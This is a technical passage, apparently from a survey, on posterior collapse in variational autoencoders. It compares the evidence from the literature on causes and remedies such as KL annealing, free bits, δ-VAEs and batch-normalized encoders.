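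Along direction $j$, the model's total variance is $v$ plus the squared length of the decoder's weights in that direction. The likelihood is highest when this total equals $\lambda_j$, so the best squared length is $\lambda_j - v$. If $v$ is already larger than $\lambda_j$, the model has too much variance in that direction even without the code, and using the code could only add more, so the best weights are zero.

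For a direction that stays in the code, the true posterior has variance $v/\lambda_j$, and its mean varies between inputs with variance $1 - v/\lambda_j$. Putting both into the formula for the KL term gives

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac{v}{\lambda_j}+\tfrac{v}{\lambda_j}-\log\tfrac{v}{\lambda_j}-1\Big) = \tfrac12\log\frac{\lambda_j}{v}$$

If the data's covariance has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25 and the noise variance is 0.5, the first direction carries $\tfrac12\log 8$, or 1.04 nats, the second carries $\tfrac12\log 2$, or 0.35 nats, and the third carries nothing. If the noise variance is 5, the code is empty.

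Lucas et al. also prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood. If the decoder's weight vectors are orthogonal, the encoder can match the true posterior, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. If they aren't, a small rotation improves the encoder's fit without changing the likelihood, so training can't get stuck there. When a linear VAE collapses, it is therefore because an empty code is the maximum-likelihood solution for that noise variance, not because of the KL term.

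In the linear model, learning the noise variance $v$ during training is enough to make both directions worth encoding. Suppose the code has two dimensions and both are empty. The best noise variance is then the average of the three eigenvalues, 1.75. This is below the largest eigenvalue, 4, so the strongest direction becomes worth encoding. Once it is in the code, the best noise variance falls to the average of the other two eigenvalues, 0.625, and the second direction becomes worth encoding too.

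Deep networks only partly follow this pattern. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200-dimensional codes on MNIST and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Noise variance | Collapsed dimensions | KL term | ELBO (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 89.9% | 28.8 | −1450.3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27.4% | 125.4 | −1022.1 |
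| Fixed at 0.1 | 3.3% | 368.7 | −3697.3 |
| Learned, starting at 10 | 73.8% | 73.8 | −1022.2 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 47.9% | 106.3 | −1011.1 |
| Learned, starting at 0.1 | 29.3% | 116.1 | −1025.4 |

When the noise variance is fixed, a higher value means more collapse, as the linear model predicts. When the variance was learned, it always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed dimensions still depended on its starting value. The linear model doesn't predict this dependence, which suggests that deep networks have poor local optima of their own. The model with the best ELBO had almost half its dimensions collapsed, so the setting that keeps the most dimensions active isn't necessarily the one to choose.

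Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the threshold to nonlinear networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They ask whether small changes to the encoder and decoder can improve the ELBO of a fully collapsed model, and find that none can once

$$\beta v > \max_j \lambda_j,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL term. They confirmed the threshold on synthetic data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, and on shrunken greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 with a largest eigenvalue of 23.78. In a third test they fixed $v$ at 1 and raised $\beta$ for a convolutional VAE on Fashion-MNIST, where the largest eigenvalue was 22.15. In each case the KL term reached zero at about the predicted point.

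The analysis covers only small changes, so it can't rule out a better solution further away. Suppose 99% of the values along some direction are 0 and 1% are 10. The variance is 0.99, so a noise variance of 1.5 is above the threshold, but a code that only flagged the rare values could still raise the average log-likelihood by about 0.27 nats. The threshold is probably a good guide for data without such outliers.

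This cause is the easiest to check, because it only takes the eigenvalues of the training data, the noise variance and the KL weight. The noise variance is easy to get wrong, since many public VAE implementations fix it at 1, as Lucas et al. point out, and rescaling the data changes the eigenvalues but not the noise. A squared-error loss has the same problem, because its weight relative to the KL term implies a noise variance.

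### A likelihood that is the same for every code

Wang and colleagues trace collapse to the model and the data. They prove that the true posterior collapses exactly when the likelihood is the same for every code, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

Whether a code is identifiable depends on the dataset as well as the architecture. If the data in Wang et al.'s two-cluster example had only one cluster, the same model could reach its best fit by making both values of the code describe that cluster, and the code would be useless. Wang et al. also fitted probabilistic PCA with a sampling method. As they raised the standard deviation of the noise to 1.5, the likelihood became nearly flat in $z$ and the posterior approached the prior. The sampling method needs no encoder, so encoder errors can't have caused this.

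Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, argues that collapse is an extreme case of an indeterminacy disputed in psychometrics in the late 1920s, when critics of the general intelligence factor pointed out that test scores don't uniquely determine a person's value on it. Peeters works with the linear factor model, where the posterior can be computed exactly. Collapse occurs when the noise dominates or too few observed variables depend on the factor.

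If $p$ variables depend equally on one factor, each with a signal-to-noise ratio $r$, the factor's posterior variance is $1/(1+pr)$, which falls as the number of variables grows. With $r=0.01$, the posterior variance is 0.91 for ten variables, close to the prior variance of 1, and 0.01 for 10,000 variables. This supports the view that collapse can come from the model rather than from training, but it provides little evidence about decoders that condition on earlier tokens, because the factor model does not.

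To prevent collapse, Wang et al. propose an injective decoder, in which different codes always give different output distributions. They build it from gradients of convex functions, which provide one-to-one mappings, and pad the code with zeros between these mappings to reach the size of the data. For text, the mapping receives the code together with a summary of the previous words. On the subsampled Yahoo data, this decoder had a KL term of 7.2 but a mutual information of only 1.1, so most of the KL term must be mismatch with the prior. A plain VAE had zero for both, and its log-likelihood was almost the same (−519.7, against −519.5 for the injective decoder). Training the injective decoder may also need computation proportional to the square of the number of parameters instead of the number itself.

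Injectivity also doesn't guarantee an informative posterior, because a decoder can give every code a different output distribution and still make the differences so small that the posterior is almost the prior. Wang et al. acknowledge that injectivity doesn't help when the true posterior is informative but the encoder has collapsed.

They conclude that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data rather than from optimization. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it applies to one setting of the parameters at a time and leaves open which setting training reaches. In their example with two clusters, a useful code and a useless one achieve the same likelihood, so only the optimization can determine which one results. Non-identifiability is best understood as an exact description of a collapsed decoder. We can observe it with the check from the previous section, which compares $\log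 p(x|z)$ across codes drawn from the prior. If the likelihood is the same across codes, the decoder ignores the code, but finding out why requires another test.

### Encoder noise that drifts towards the prior

*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) describes how individual dimensions collapse during training. The KL term pushes a dimension's standard deviation $\sigma$ towards 1 with a strength of $1/\sigma-\sigma$. The reconstruction term pushes $\sigma$ down, because the decoder does better with a less noisy code. On MNIST, the dimensions of a plain VAE split into two groups, one with low $\sigma$ and one with $\sigma$ close to 1. Demisse calls this distribution polarized and takes it as the sign of developing collapse.

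Near $\sigma=1$, the gradient from the KL term shrinks in proportion to $1-\sigma$. If the gradient from reconstruction shrinks faster, the KL term outweighs it and the dimension stays collapsed. A noisier dimension also carries less information, roughly $-\log\sigma$ nats when the codes overall match the prior. That is 0.69 nats at $\sigma=0.5$ but only 0.11 at $\sigma=0.9$. The decoder then gains less from the dimension, which further weakens the gradient from reconstruction.

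The proposed remedy reduces the noise that the decoder receives. The sampling step uses $\sigma^\lambda$ instead of $\sigma$, with an exponent $\lambda\ge 1$ for each dimension, while the KL term still uses the original $\sigma$:

$$z = \mu + \sigma^{\lambda}\epsilon, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(1,\; \frac{\log(1-1/\delta)}{2\log\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\delta>1$ is a setting. Substituting the exponent shows that every dimension with $\sigma$ above the threshold $\sqrt{1-1/\delta}$ receives noise exactly equal in size to that threshold. With $\delta=1.01$, the decoder receives a dimension at $\sigma=0.9$ with a noise level of 0.1.

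On MNIST, this raised the number of active units from 14 to 29 out of 30. Demisse also tested a PixelCNN, an autoregressive image decoder, on CIFAR-10. In the plain VAE, 378 of 512 dimensions collapsed. The modified model kept all 512 active, and its decoder was 6.2 times as sensitive to the code. The two models' scores hardly differed, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension.

A better score on the modified objective doesn't show that the model describes the data better. The KL term is computed for a noisier code than the decoder receives, so it understates the information in the code, and the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The strongest setting on Omniglot also produced worse images from codes drawn from the prior, because the codes used in training had moved away from the prior.

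The explanation of the cause is less well supported than the effect of the remedy. Demisse assumes that the reconstruction gradient fades quickly near $\sigma=1$, and says that autoregressive decoders behave this way, but a fading gradient could equally result from the decoder having already learned to ignore the code. In theory, a dimension should also collapse when the ratio of the reconstruction gradient to the push from the KL term falls below 1, but on CIFAR-10 the ratio that separated active from collapsed dimensions was about 0.006. A histogram of $\sigma$ across dimensions, plotted every few epochs, is still useful because it shows which dimensions are drifting towards the prior before the problem is visible in the total KL term.

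### Objective or optimization

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers studied different models. In a linear VAE with too much decoder noise, collapse is the global optimum, so Li and colleagues are right that it isn't merely an optimization failure. In the recurrent text models that He and colleagues studied, ordinary training missed a solution with a better likelihood, so optimization was at least partly responsible. Neither finding shows what happens in the other setting.

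The two positions do conflict over a given model, and one can test them by training the same architecture twice, once in the ordinary way and once with aggressive encoder updates, finishing both runs on the ordinary ELBO, and comparing their final ELBOs on the training data. If the collapsed model scores higher, the objective favours an empty code, at least with this encoder. If the model with the working code scores higher, ordinary training got stuck. If the two are about equal, the starting point and the training schedule probably decide whether the model uses its code. The ELBO is the right measure here, rather than a tighter estimate of the likelihood, because it includes the encoder's error.

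Information preference is the most plausible explanation for a strong autoregressive decoder, since it gets stronger as the decoder improves. Lag is also plausible, and the best evidence for it comes from recurrent text decoders. Aggressive training had a smaller effect on the 13-layer PixelCNN that He et al. used on Omniglot, raising the KL term from the plain VAE's 1.5 to 2.5. The noise threshold doesn't apply to text decoders, because they output word probabilities and have no noise variance to set. Li et al. leave such decoders to future work.

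The test result also determines how much has to change. If the encoder was lagging, extra encoder updates can fix the collapse without changing the ELBO objective, though training then takes two to four times as much compute. If the ELBO itself is higher with an empty code, better optimization will only make the model collapse more reliably, so the fix has to change the objective, the encoder's family of distributions or the information available to the decoder.

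## Raising the weight on the KL term gradually

KL annealing changes the objective only for the first part of training. It multiplies the KL term by a weight $\beta_t$ that starts at or near 0 and climbs to 1, so training minimises

$$D + \beta_t R,$$

where $D$ is the distortion and $R$ the rate. Once the weight reaches 1, this is the negative ELBO again, and the rest of the run is ordinary VAE training.

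A code can be worth using at a low KL weight even if it isn't at full weight. The dimension with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ has a KL term of 3.8 nats, but at a weight of 0.1 it only has to improve the reconstruction by 0.38 nats to be worth using. In the invented example of models A and B, A ignores its code but has the better total under the plain ELBO, 100 against 101 for B. At a weight of 0.5 the totals are 99.95 for A and 96.5 for B, and B stays ahead until the weight reaches about 0.89. The hope is that the decoder learns to use the code while the weight is low, and that by the end the code improves the reconstruction enough to justify the full KL term.

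### Choosing a schedule

The simplest schedule raises the weight linearly. Junxian He and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten epochs, and others start at 0. Bowman and colleagues, who introduced the method for text, used a sigmoid curve, which stays low for a while and then climbs steeply.

There is little evidence that the shape of the schedule matters. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) compared a tanh curve with a straight line and found that both gave sentences of similar quality from random codes. The tanh model reconstructed its inputs somewhat better, but the two schedules apparently also differed in length. A model with several codes can use a separate schedule for each, as in *Var-JEPA* (2026), which sets the duration and final weight separately for three latent variables.

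The length of the schedule probably matters more. If the weight rises too fast, the decoder has no time to learn to use the code, and if it rises too slowly, the model trains on the wrong objective for much of the run. Pelsmaeker and Aziz tuned the increment with an automatic search of 25 full training runs on the Penn Treebank. They ended up with 0.00002 per step, so the weight took 50,000 steps to go from 0 to 1.

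### The original experiment

Bowman and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, as both encoder and decoder. They observed that an LSTM decoder is sensitive to small changes in its hidden state, such as those caused by a randomly sampled code. The decoder therefore first learns to ignore the code and improves its predictions using the previous words, which is easier. After that, almost no gradient passes between decoder and encoder, and the KL term stays at zero.

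*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which trains a VAE-like network on visual puzzles, describes the same problem. Parts of the code whose KL term fell to zero never recovered, even when the training procedure held the KL term above a minimum. If that is typical, the early phase of training matters a great deal.

Bowman and colleagues plotted the unweighted KL term over the first 50,000 steps on the Penn Treebank. It rose sharply while the weight was small and information was only lightly penalized, dropped substantially as the weight increased, and then climbed slowly as the model learned to pack more information into the code. They saw this pattern often. In a failed run the KL term also rises at first, but then falls to zero and stays there. An early rise is therefore not evidence of success, and the KL term needs monitoring for some time after the weight reaches 1.

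The language-modelling results are weaker evidence for annealing than its later popularity suggests. The VAE with a KL term of 2 also used word dropout, tuned to hide 38% of the previous words from the decoder. The paper reports that training without both techniques reliably gave a KL term of zero, but it has no figure for annealing alone. The VAE fitted the training data better than the plain language model, at 98 nats against 100, but this advantage didn't carry over to the test data.

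### Repeating the schedule

In *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2019) propose annealing the KL weight several times in one training run. They describe an autoregressive decoder as having two paths to the output, one through the code and one through the previous words. At the start of ordinary training, the code is mostly noise and the KL term pushes it further towards noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the previous words. Annealing temporarily removes that push, but with a weight near zero the encoder's distributions shrink almost to points, so the decoder first trains on codes unlike those it will receive later.

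Their schedule divides $T$ training steps into $M$ cycles. Within each cycle the weight rises during a fraction $r$ of the steps and then stays at 1:

$$\beta_t = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{r}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{(t-1) \bmod \lceil T/M\rceil}{T/M}$$

The defaults are $M=4$ and $r=0.5$. In a run of 40,000 steps, each of the four cycles raises the weight from 0 to 1 over 5,000 steps and holds it at 1 for another 5,000. Each later cycle starts with an encoder already trained on the full objective. The last cycle ends at a weight of 1, so the final objective is still the ELBO.

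On the Penn Treebank, replacing a single ten-epoch rise with the cyclical schedule increased the KL term from 0.9 to 2.0 and improved the negative ELBO slightly, from 102.6 to 102.5. The KL term increased more, from 0.3 to 4.1, in a model that generates replies in telephone conversations. When replying to a remark about choosing a college, the model trained with the single rise mostly produced "i'm not sure", while the model trained with the cyclical schedule gave varied replies.

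Fu and colleagues had also restarted the learning rate in every cycle, so they tested the two changes separately. With a constant learning rate, cycling the KL weight raised the KL term from 0.86 to 1.46. Cycling only the learning rate gave 0.75, so the gain came from cycling the KL weight.

### Results from other groups

Later comparisons are much less favourable. Li, He and colleagues (*A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, 2019) ran both schedules on three datasets, including SNLI, a collection of short sentences. Long, Cao and Cheung (*On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*, 2019) tested the cyclical schedule on longer texts and concluded that annealing alone isn't enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (*Implicit Deep Latent Variable Models for Text Generation*, 2019) got better results on the Penn Treebank, though two of them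 had also worked on the cyclical schedule. The table gives the KL term at the end of training.

| Study | Dataset | Single rise | Cyclical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Penn Treebank | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | Penn Treebank | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Pelsmaeker and Aziz | Penn Treebank | 3.3 | – |
| Li, He and colleagues | Penn Treebank | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Li, He and colleagues | SNLI | 1.4 | 3.6 |
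| Li, He and colleagues | Yahoo | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| He and colleagues | Yahoo | 0.0 | – |
| He and colleagues | Yelp | 0.0 | – |
| Long and colleagues | Yahoo | – | 0.0 |
| Long and colleagues | Yelp | – | 0.4 |

Raising the KL weight once, without repeating the rise, never prevented collapse on Yahoo or Yelp, whose texts average 80 to 100 words. He and colleagues got a KL of zero in all five restarts on both datasets. On the Penn Treebank, the final KL ranges from 0.0 to 3.3, and differences in schedule explain only part of that range. Fu and colleagues and Li, He and colleagues both raised the weight linearly from 0 to 1 over ten epochs, but only one of the two groups avoided collapse, and its KL was small.

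The optimizer may be one reason. When Li, He and colleagues ran the cyclical schedule with plain stochastic gradient descent, the KL term fell from 1.4 to 0.0 on the Penn Treebank and from 2.8 to 0.03 on Yahoo. Pelsmaeker and Aziz used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and raised the weight much more slowly, over 50,000 steps. Ten epochs of the Penn Treebank contain about 420,000 sentences, so 50,000 steps cover more than ten epochs at any batch size above about eight.

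The cyclical schedule could make the model worse even when it kept the code in use. On Yahoo, Li, He and colleagues measured a negative log-likelihood of 335.7 with the cyclical schedule, 328.6 with a single rise and 328.0 for a language model without a code. The cyclical schedule's KL term was 2.8, which is too little to justify a loss of almost eight nats relative to the language model.

### What annealing can repair

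Annealing can help when a bad start is the problem. The best evidence comes from combining it with semi-amortized training, which refines the encoder's distribution for each input. Without annealing, the code in semi-amortized models carried almost no information on Yahoo and Yelp. When He and colleagues added annealing, the KL term on Yahoo rose to 5.2 and the negative log-likelihood fell from 329.2 to 327.2. On Yelp, the KL term rose to 2.8 and the negative log-likelihood fell by 1.9 nats. Both versions finished training on the same objective, so the run without annealing had missed a better model. With annealing alone, the model still collapsed on the same data, which suggests that the early KL penalty and the inaccurate encoder were both obstacles.

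Starting with a good encoder isn't enough to prevent collapse either. Li, He and colleagues first trained an encoder as part of a plain autoencoder, then paired it with a fresh decoder and switched to the full ELBO, and the code collapsed immediately. This suggests that collapse isn't simply due to a lack of good codes early on. An untrained decoder can't yet use good codes, but the KL term penalizes them in full from the first step. With annealing, the same encoder kept a KL term of 1.0, and the model beat the plain language model by 0.6 nats. They suspect that the KL term stayed so small because the schedule eventually returns to the full ELBO, which pulls the model towards collapse. Their remedy combines this pretraining with free bits.

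In a linear VAE, we can work out exactly what annealing does. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, analyse data with one signal direction of strength $\rho$ and background noise of strength $\eta$, and a decoder whose noise variance is fixed at 1. If the weight on the KL term stays above $\rho+\eta$, the code collapses no matter how long training lasts. This is the same threshold as in the previous section, because $\rho+\eta$ is the variance of the data along the signal direction.

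They then let the weight follow $\beta(t)=\tanh(\gamma t)$, which rises faster for larger $\gamma$. One unit of time is a number of updates equal to the dimension of the data. The model ends in exactly the same state as with a constant weight of 1, and only the speed of training changes. At a high weight, the error stays on a long plateau before the model picks up the signal. A well-chosen $\gamma$ brings the model close to its final state sooner.

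A slow schedule delays convergence. Late in training, the gap between the weight and 1 shrinks like $e^{-2\gamma t}$, while the model with a constant weight approaches its final state like $e^{-kt}$ for some rate $k$. If $2\gamma$ is smaller than $k$, the schedule limits how fast the model converges. For $\rho=\eta=1$ and a learning rate of 1, $k$ is $(3-\sqrt5)/2$, or 0.38, so $\gamma$ should be above 0.19. At $\gamma=0.19$, the weight reaches 0.95 after about ten updates per data dimension.

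This result shows that temporarily changing the KL weight does not move the optimum. It doesn't show whether annealing can keep a text VAE from collapsing, because with small learning rates the linear model reaches the global optimum even without annealing, so there is no bad solution to avoid.

The same limit applies when the decoder's noise is too high. The collapse threshold of Li, Zhang and colleagues applies to the KL weight reached at the end of annealing. If the largest eigenvalue is 4 and the noise variance is 5, the model is in the collapsed region at any final weight above 0.8.

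*Spherical VAE with Cluster-Aware Feasible Regions* (2026) tested annealing under such conditions. With the noise variance at twice the largest eigenvalue, annealing raised the KL term from 0.32 to 0.45 on synthetic data and from 0.18 to 0.31 on CIFAR-10. At five times the largest eigenvalue, the annealed models had KL terms of about 0.1, which may be above zero only because training stopped before the collapse was complete.

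### Keeping the weight below 1

If an empty code maximises the ELBO, one can stop raising the KL weight $\beta$ before it reaches 1, or hold it constant below 1 from the start. At the new optimum, one more nat of rate reduces distortion by $\beta$ nats instead of one. Either change alters the final state, but the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed noise variance $v$, a lower weight may be a correction rather than a distortion. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ shows why:

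$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{2v} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \beta\left(\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{2\beta v} + \mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the decoder's output. The model trains exactly like an ordinary VAE with noise variance $\beta v$. In the linear model of Ichikawa and Hukushima, the error is lowest at $\beta=\eta$, where this effective variance equals the real noise variance in the data. When $\beta$ is smaller, any spare dimensions of the code start to fit noise.

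A decoder that outputs word or pixel probabilities has no noise variance to correct, so a low weight there buys information at the expense of the likelihood. How much it costs depends on the data and the weight. These are the figures of He and colleagues for Omniglot, with an autoregressive image decoder:

| KL weight | Negative log-likelihood | KL term | Active units (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 105.96 | 69.6 | 32.0 |
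| 0.4 | 96.09 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| 0.6 | 92.14 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| 0.8 | 89.15 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 89.41 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Annealed to 1 | 89.21 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| No code | 89.73 | – | – |

A weight of 0.8 gives the best likelihood of these settings, and its KL term is five times that of the annealed model. Likelihood worsens quickly at lower weights. But on Yahoo, a weight of 0.8 gave a KL term of zero, and the model made substantial use of the code only once the weight fell to between 0.6 and 0.4. A weight that prevents collapse on one dataset may therefore fail to prevent it on another.

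He and colleagues attribute the loss at low weights to the mismatch between the average posterior and the prior. The decoder trains on codes that the prior rarely produces, so the model as a whole fits the data badly. The ceiling on their mutual information estimate probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is, but the extreme case still fits their explanation. In *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models*, the VAE behaved like a plain autoencoder when the weight was held at 0.001.

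Fu and colleagues tested on the Penn Treebank whether the cyclical schedule helped only by lowering the average weight. They raised the weight once and stopped at 0.5. The KL term reached 9.6, but the negative ELBO was 107.0, more than four nats worse than with a final weight of 1. Fang and colleagues found that the same weight worsened the ELBO by only about two nats. Both figures include the encoder's error, which tends to grow with the amount of information in the code, so the actual likelihood may have worsened by less.

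Pelsmaeker and Aziz avoided this problem by estimating the likelihood with 1,000 samples per sentence. They searched for a constant weight and chose 0.66, which gave a KL term of 5.3 and a perplexity of 101.7 on validation data. Perplexity was 103.7 with tuned annealing and 107.1 for the plain language model. Moderately reducing the weight can therefore improve the model as well as the code, but finding this value took another 25 training runs. Pelsmaeker and Aziz doubt such settings carry over to other datasets, and recommend choosing the rate directly and letting training adjust the weight to reach it.

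## Setting a minimum amount of information

A KL weight controls the rate only indirectly, whereas free bits sets an amount of information. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, introduced it for image models with many layers of codes. They divide the dimensions of the code into $K$ groups and minimise

$$D + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max(\lambda, R_j),$$

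where $R_j$ is the KL term of group $j$, averaged over the current batch, and $\lambda$ is the minimum in nats.

Suppose three groups have KL terms of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalties are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, or 3.0 in total, although the KL terms add up to 2.6. The first group's penalty is 0.5 whether its KL term is 0.1 or 0.4, so no gradient pushes that term down, and the encoder can add another 0.4 nats to the group without increasing the penalty. In the third group, each further nat adds a full nat to the loss, as it would under the ELBO.

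Kingma and colleagues intended free bits, like annealing, to keep the code from collapsing early in training. Annealing relaxes the penalty temporarily, but free bits removes it from the first $\lambda$ nats throughout training, so there is no schedule to tune.

The minimum does not always determine the final rate. Chen and colleagues allowed 0.01 nats per pixel on MNIST, about 7.8 nats per image, but their model ended at 13.3, so the minimum mostly protected the code early in training. In Bosc and Vincent's text VAEs, by contrast, the KL term settled almost exactly at the minimum, so setting $\lambda$ for such a model effectively sets its rate.

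On CIFAR-10, Kingma and colleagues tried minimums from 0.125 to 8 nats per group and found that those from 0.125 to 2 improved the likelihood. These values don't carry over to text. Two nats in each of 32 dimensions would be 64 nats, roughly ten times what most text VAEs encode. Pelsmaeker and Aziz searched for the best total on the Penn Treebank and found it was 5 nats. As they raised the target towards 50, performance worsened quickly once the target passed 20.

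### One minimum for the whole code, or one per dimension

The encoder can put all the free information into a few dimensions if the minimum applies to the total KL term, but it has to spread the information out to get the full allowance if each dimension has its own minimum. Li, He and colleagues compared the two on the Penn Treebank with a 32-dimensional code. Their $\lambda$ appears to be a total that they split evenly across dimensions, since a setting of 7 gave a KL term of 6.7 and $\lambda$ is labelled a target KL in their training script. In that case, 7 nats is about 0.22 per dimension.

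| Minimum | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101.4 | 101.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 nats on the total | 99.6 | 98.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 7 nats on the total | 102.8 | 95.6 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 3 nats, split | 100.5 | 99.9 | 3.0 | 32 |
| 7 nats, split | 104.1 | 99.0 | 6.7 | 32 |

With a minimum of 7 nats, the single version improved reconstruction by 5.6 nats and the split version by only 2.3, for about the same KL term. The penalties explain why the split version uses so many dimensions. If the encoder put all 7 nats into four dimensions, the other 28 would still add 0.22 nats each, for a total penalty of about 13. Spreading the 7 nats evenly reduces the penalty to 7, but each dimension then carries a weak, noisy signal, which is probably harder for the decoder to learn from.

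Papers also often leave implicit whether the minimum $\lambda$ applies to the batch average, as in Kingma and colleagues, or to each input's own KL term, as in the formula in Li, He and colleagues. Suppose two inputs have KL terms of 0 and 1 in one dimension, and the minimum is 0.5. Their average is within the allowance, but if the minimum applies to each input, the second exceeds it and can't use the first's unused allowance. The batch version therefore leaves more room for inputs that need different amounts of information.

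### Removing the jump at the threshold

The gradient of the free bits objective is discontinuous, because the KL term contributes nothing just below the minimum and its full gradient just above it. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues found free bits hard to optimize and sensitive to its settings in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* (2019).

Chen and colleagues proposed soft free bits, which keeps the target $\lambda$ but reaches it by adjusting a weight $\gamma$ on the whole KL term, with $0<\gamma\le1$. The weight goes up by 10% when the KL term is more than about 5% above the target, and down by 10% when it is below the target. With a target of 5 nats and a weight of 0.5, a KL term of 5.4 would raise the weight to 0.55, and one of 4.8 would lower it to 0.45. The gradient no longer jumps between zero and its full size, but the user now has to choose a tolerance and a step size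 as well as a target.

Pelsmaeker and Aziz get rid of those extra settings by treating the minimum as a constraint: maximise the ELBO subject to $R\ge r$. They introduce a multiplier $u\ge0$ and minimise

$$D + R + u(r-R) = D + (1-u)R + ur$$

over the encoder and decoder, while the multiplier follows

$$u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; u + \rho\,(r-R)\big)$$

with a learning rate $\rho$. If the rate is too low, $u$ grows and the effective KL weight $1-u$ shrinks. (The paper prints this update with the opposite sign, which would push $u$ the wrong way, so anyone implementing it should check.) If the model exceeds the target without help, $u$ falls to zero and the objective is the plain ELBO. Nothing in the formula stops $u$ from passing 1, though. The weight would then be negative, and training would reward a larger KL term whether or not the decoder benefited.

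In practice the three methods perform about equally well. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity was 101.9 with free bits, 101.0 with soft free bits and 102.1 with the learned multiplier, with standard deviations across runs of 0.5 to 0.8. All three did better than tuned annealing, which had a perplexity of 103.7. The multiplier gives more control over the rate, since it reached its target earlier in training, while free bits did not reach the target rate when it was set high. The multiplier did less well on longer texts. On Yahoo, with a target of 5 nats, its negative log-likelihood was 328.1, about the same as the plain language model's and 1.4 nats worse than that of aggressive encoder training with annealing, which is slower to train.

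### Building the minimum into the encoder

All of these methods alter the training objective. Razavi and colleagues keep the ELBO unchanged and instead restrict the distributions so that the KL term can't fall below a chosen $\delta$ for any setting of the parameters. They call the resulting model a δ-VAE and call $\delta$ the committed rate.

The simplest version fixes the encoder's standard deviation at a value other than the prior's. With $\sigma=0.5$, a dimension's KL term is at least $\tfrac12(0.25-\log 0.25-1)$, or 0.32 nats, even if $\mu=0$. The weakness of this idea is that an encoder can meet the minimum without transmitting any information, for example by outputting $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.5$ for every input.

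Their main version uses a sequence of codes, such as one for each row of an image. Under the prior, consecutive codes are correlated, with $z_t=\alpha z_{t-1}$ plus noise, but the encoder samples each code independently given the input. Independent samples can't match a correlated prior, so for $n$ steps each dimension has a KL term of at least

$$\tfrac12\big[(n-2)\log(1+\alpha^2)-\log(1-\alpha^2)\big].$$

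For 32 rows and $\alpha=0.5$, this is 3.5 nats. A larger $\alpha$ commits the model to more.

With this design, a strong autoregressive decoder on CIFAR-10 reached 2.83 bits per dimension, the same as without a code, while the code carried a small amount of information about each image. On a large corpus of news sentences, the loss was 3.58 nats per token, compared with 3.55 without a code. To get both results, Razavi and colleagues had to train a separate network to approximate the average posterior and use it in place of the prior, because the encoder's codes can't match the prior's. On CIFAR-10 this cut the rate by more than half at the same performance, which suggests that much of the committed rate came from the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the prior.

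Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, address the encoder that gives every input the same output. They apply batch normalization, a standard rescaling step, to the encoder's means. Within each batch, the means for a dimension then have a fixed variance $\gamma^2$ around a learned centre $b$. Since $\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2$ is never below 1, the formula for the Gaussian KL term gives, for $n$ dimensions,

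$$R \;\ge\; \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\mu_j^2] \;=\; \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\gamma^2+b_j^2) \;\ge\; \frac{n\gamma^2}{2}.$$

With 32 dimensions and $\gamma=0.6$, the minimum is 5.8 nats. The means must differ between inputs, which a committed rate alone doesn't require. These are the results on Yahoo, averaged over five runs. Some of the figures come from earlier papers.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | KL term | Mutual information | Active units (of 32) |
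|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free bits, minimum 4 | 331.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| δ-VAE, 0.1 per dimension | 330.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Batch normalization, $\gamma=0.6$ | 326.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Pretrained encoder, free bits, minimum 4 | 326.2 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| Pretrained encoder, δ-VAE, 0.15 per dimension | 331.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| Pretrained encoder, batch normalization, $\gamma=0.6$ | 326.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 32.0 |

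The δ-VAE's KL term is 3.2, exactly the committed rate of 0.1 for each of 32 dimensions, but its mutual information is zero, so it still collapsed. This is the simple version with independent dimensions, so the result doesn't contradict the image results of Razavi and colleagues.

Batch normalization achieved a likelihood that matched that of aggressive training with annealing, and it took only 4% longer to train than a plain VAE. The number of active units is uninformative for this method, because it sets the variance of every mean to 0.36, far above the threshold for counting a unit as active.

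### Quantized codes

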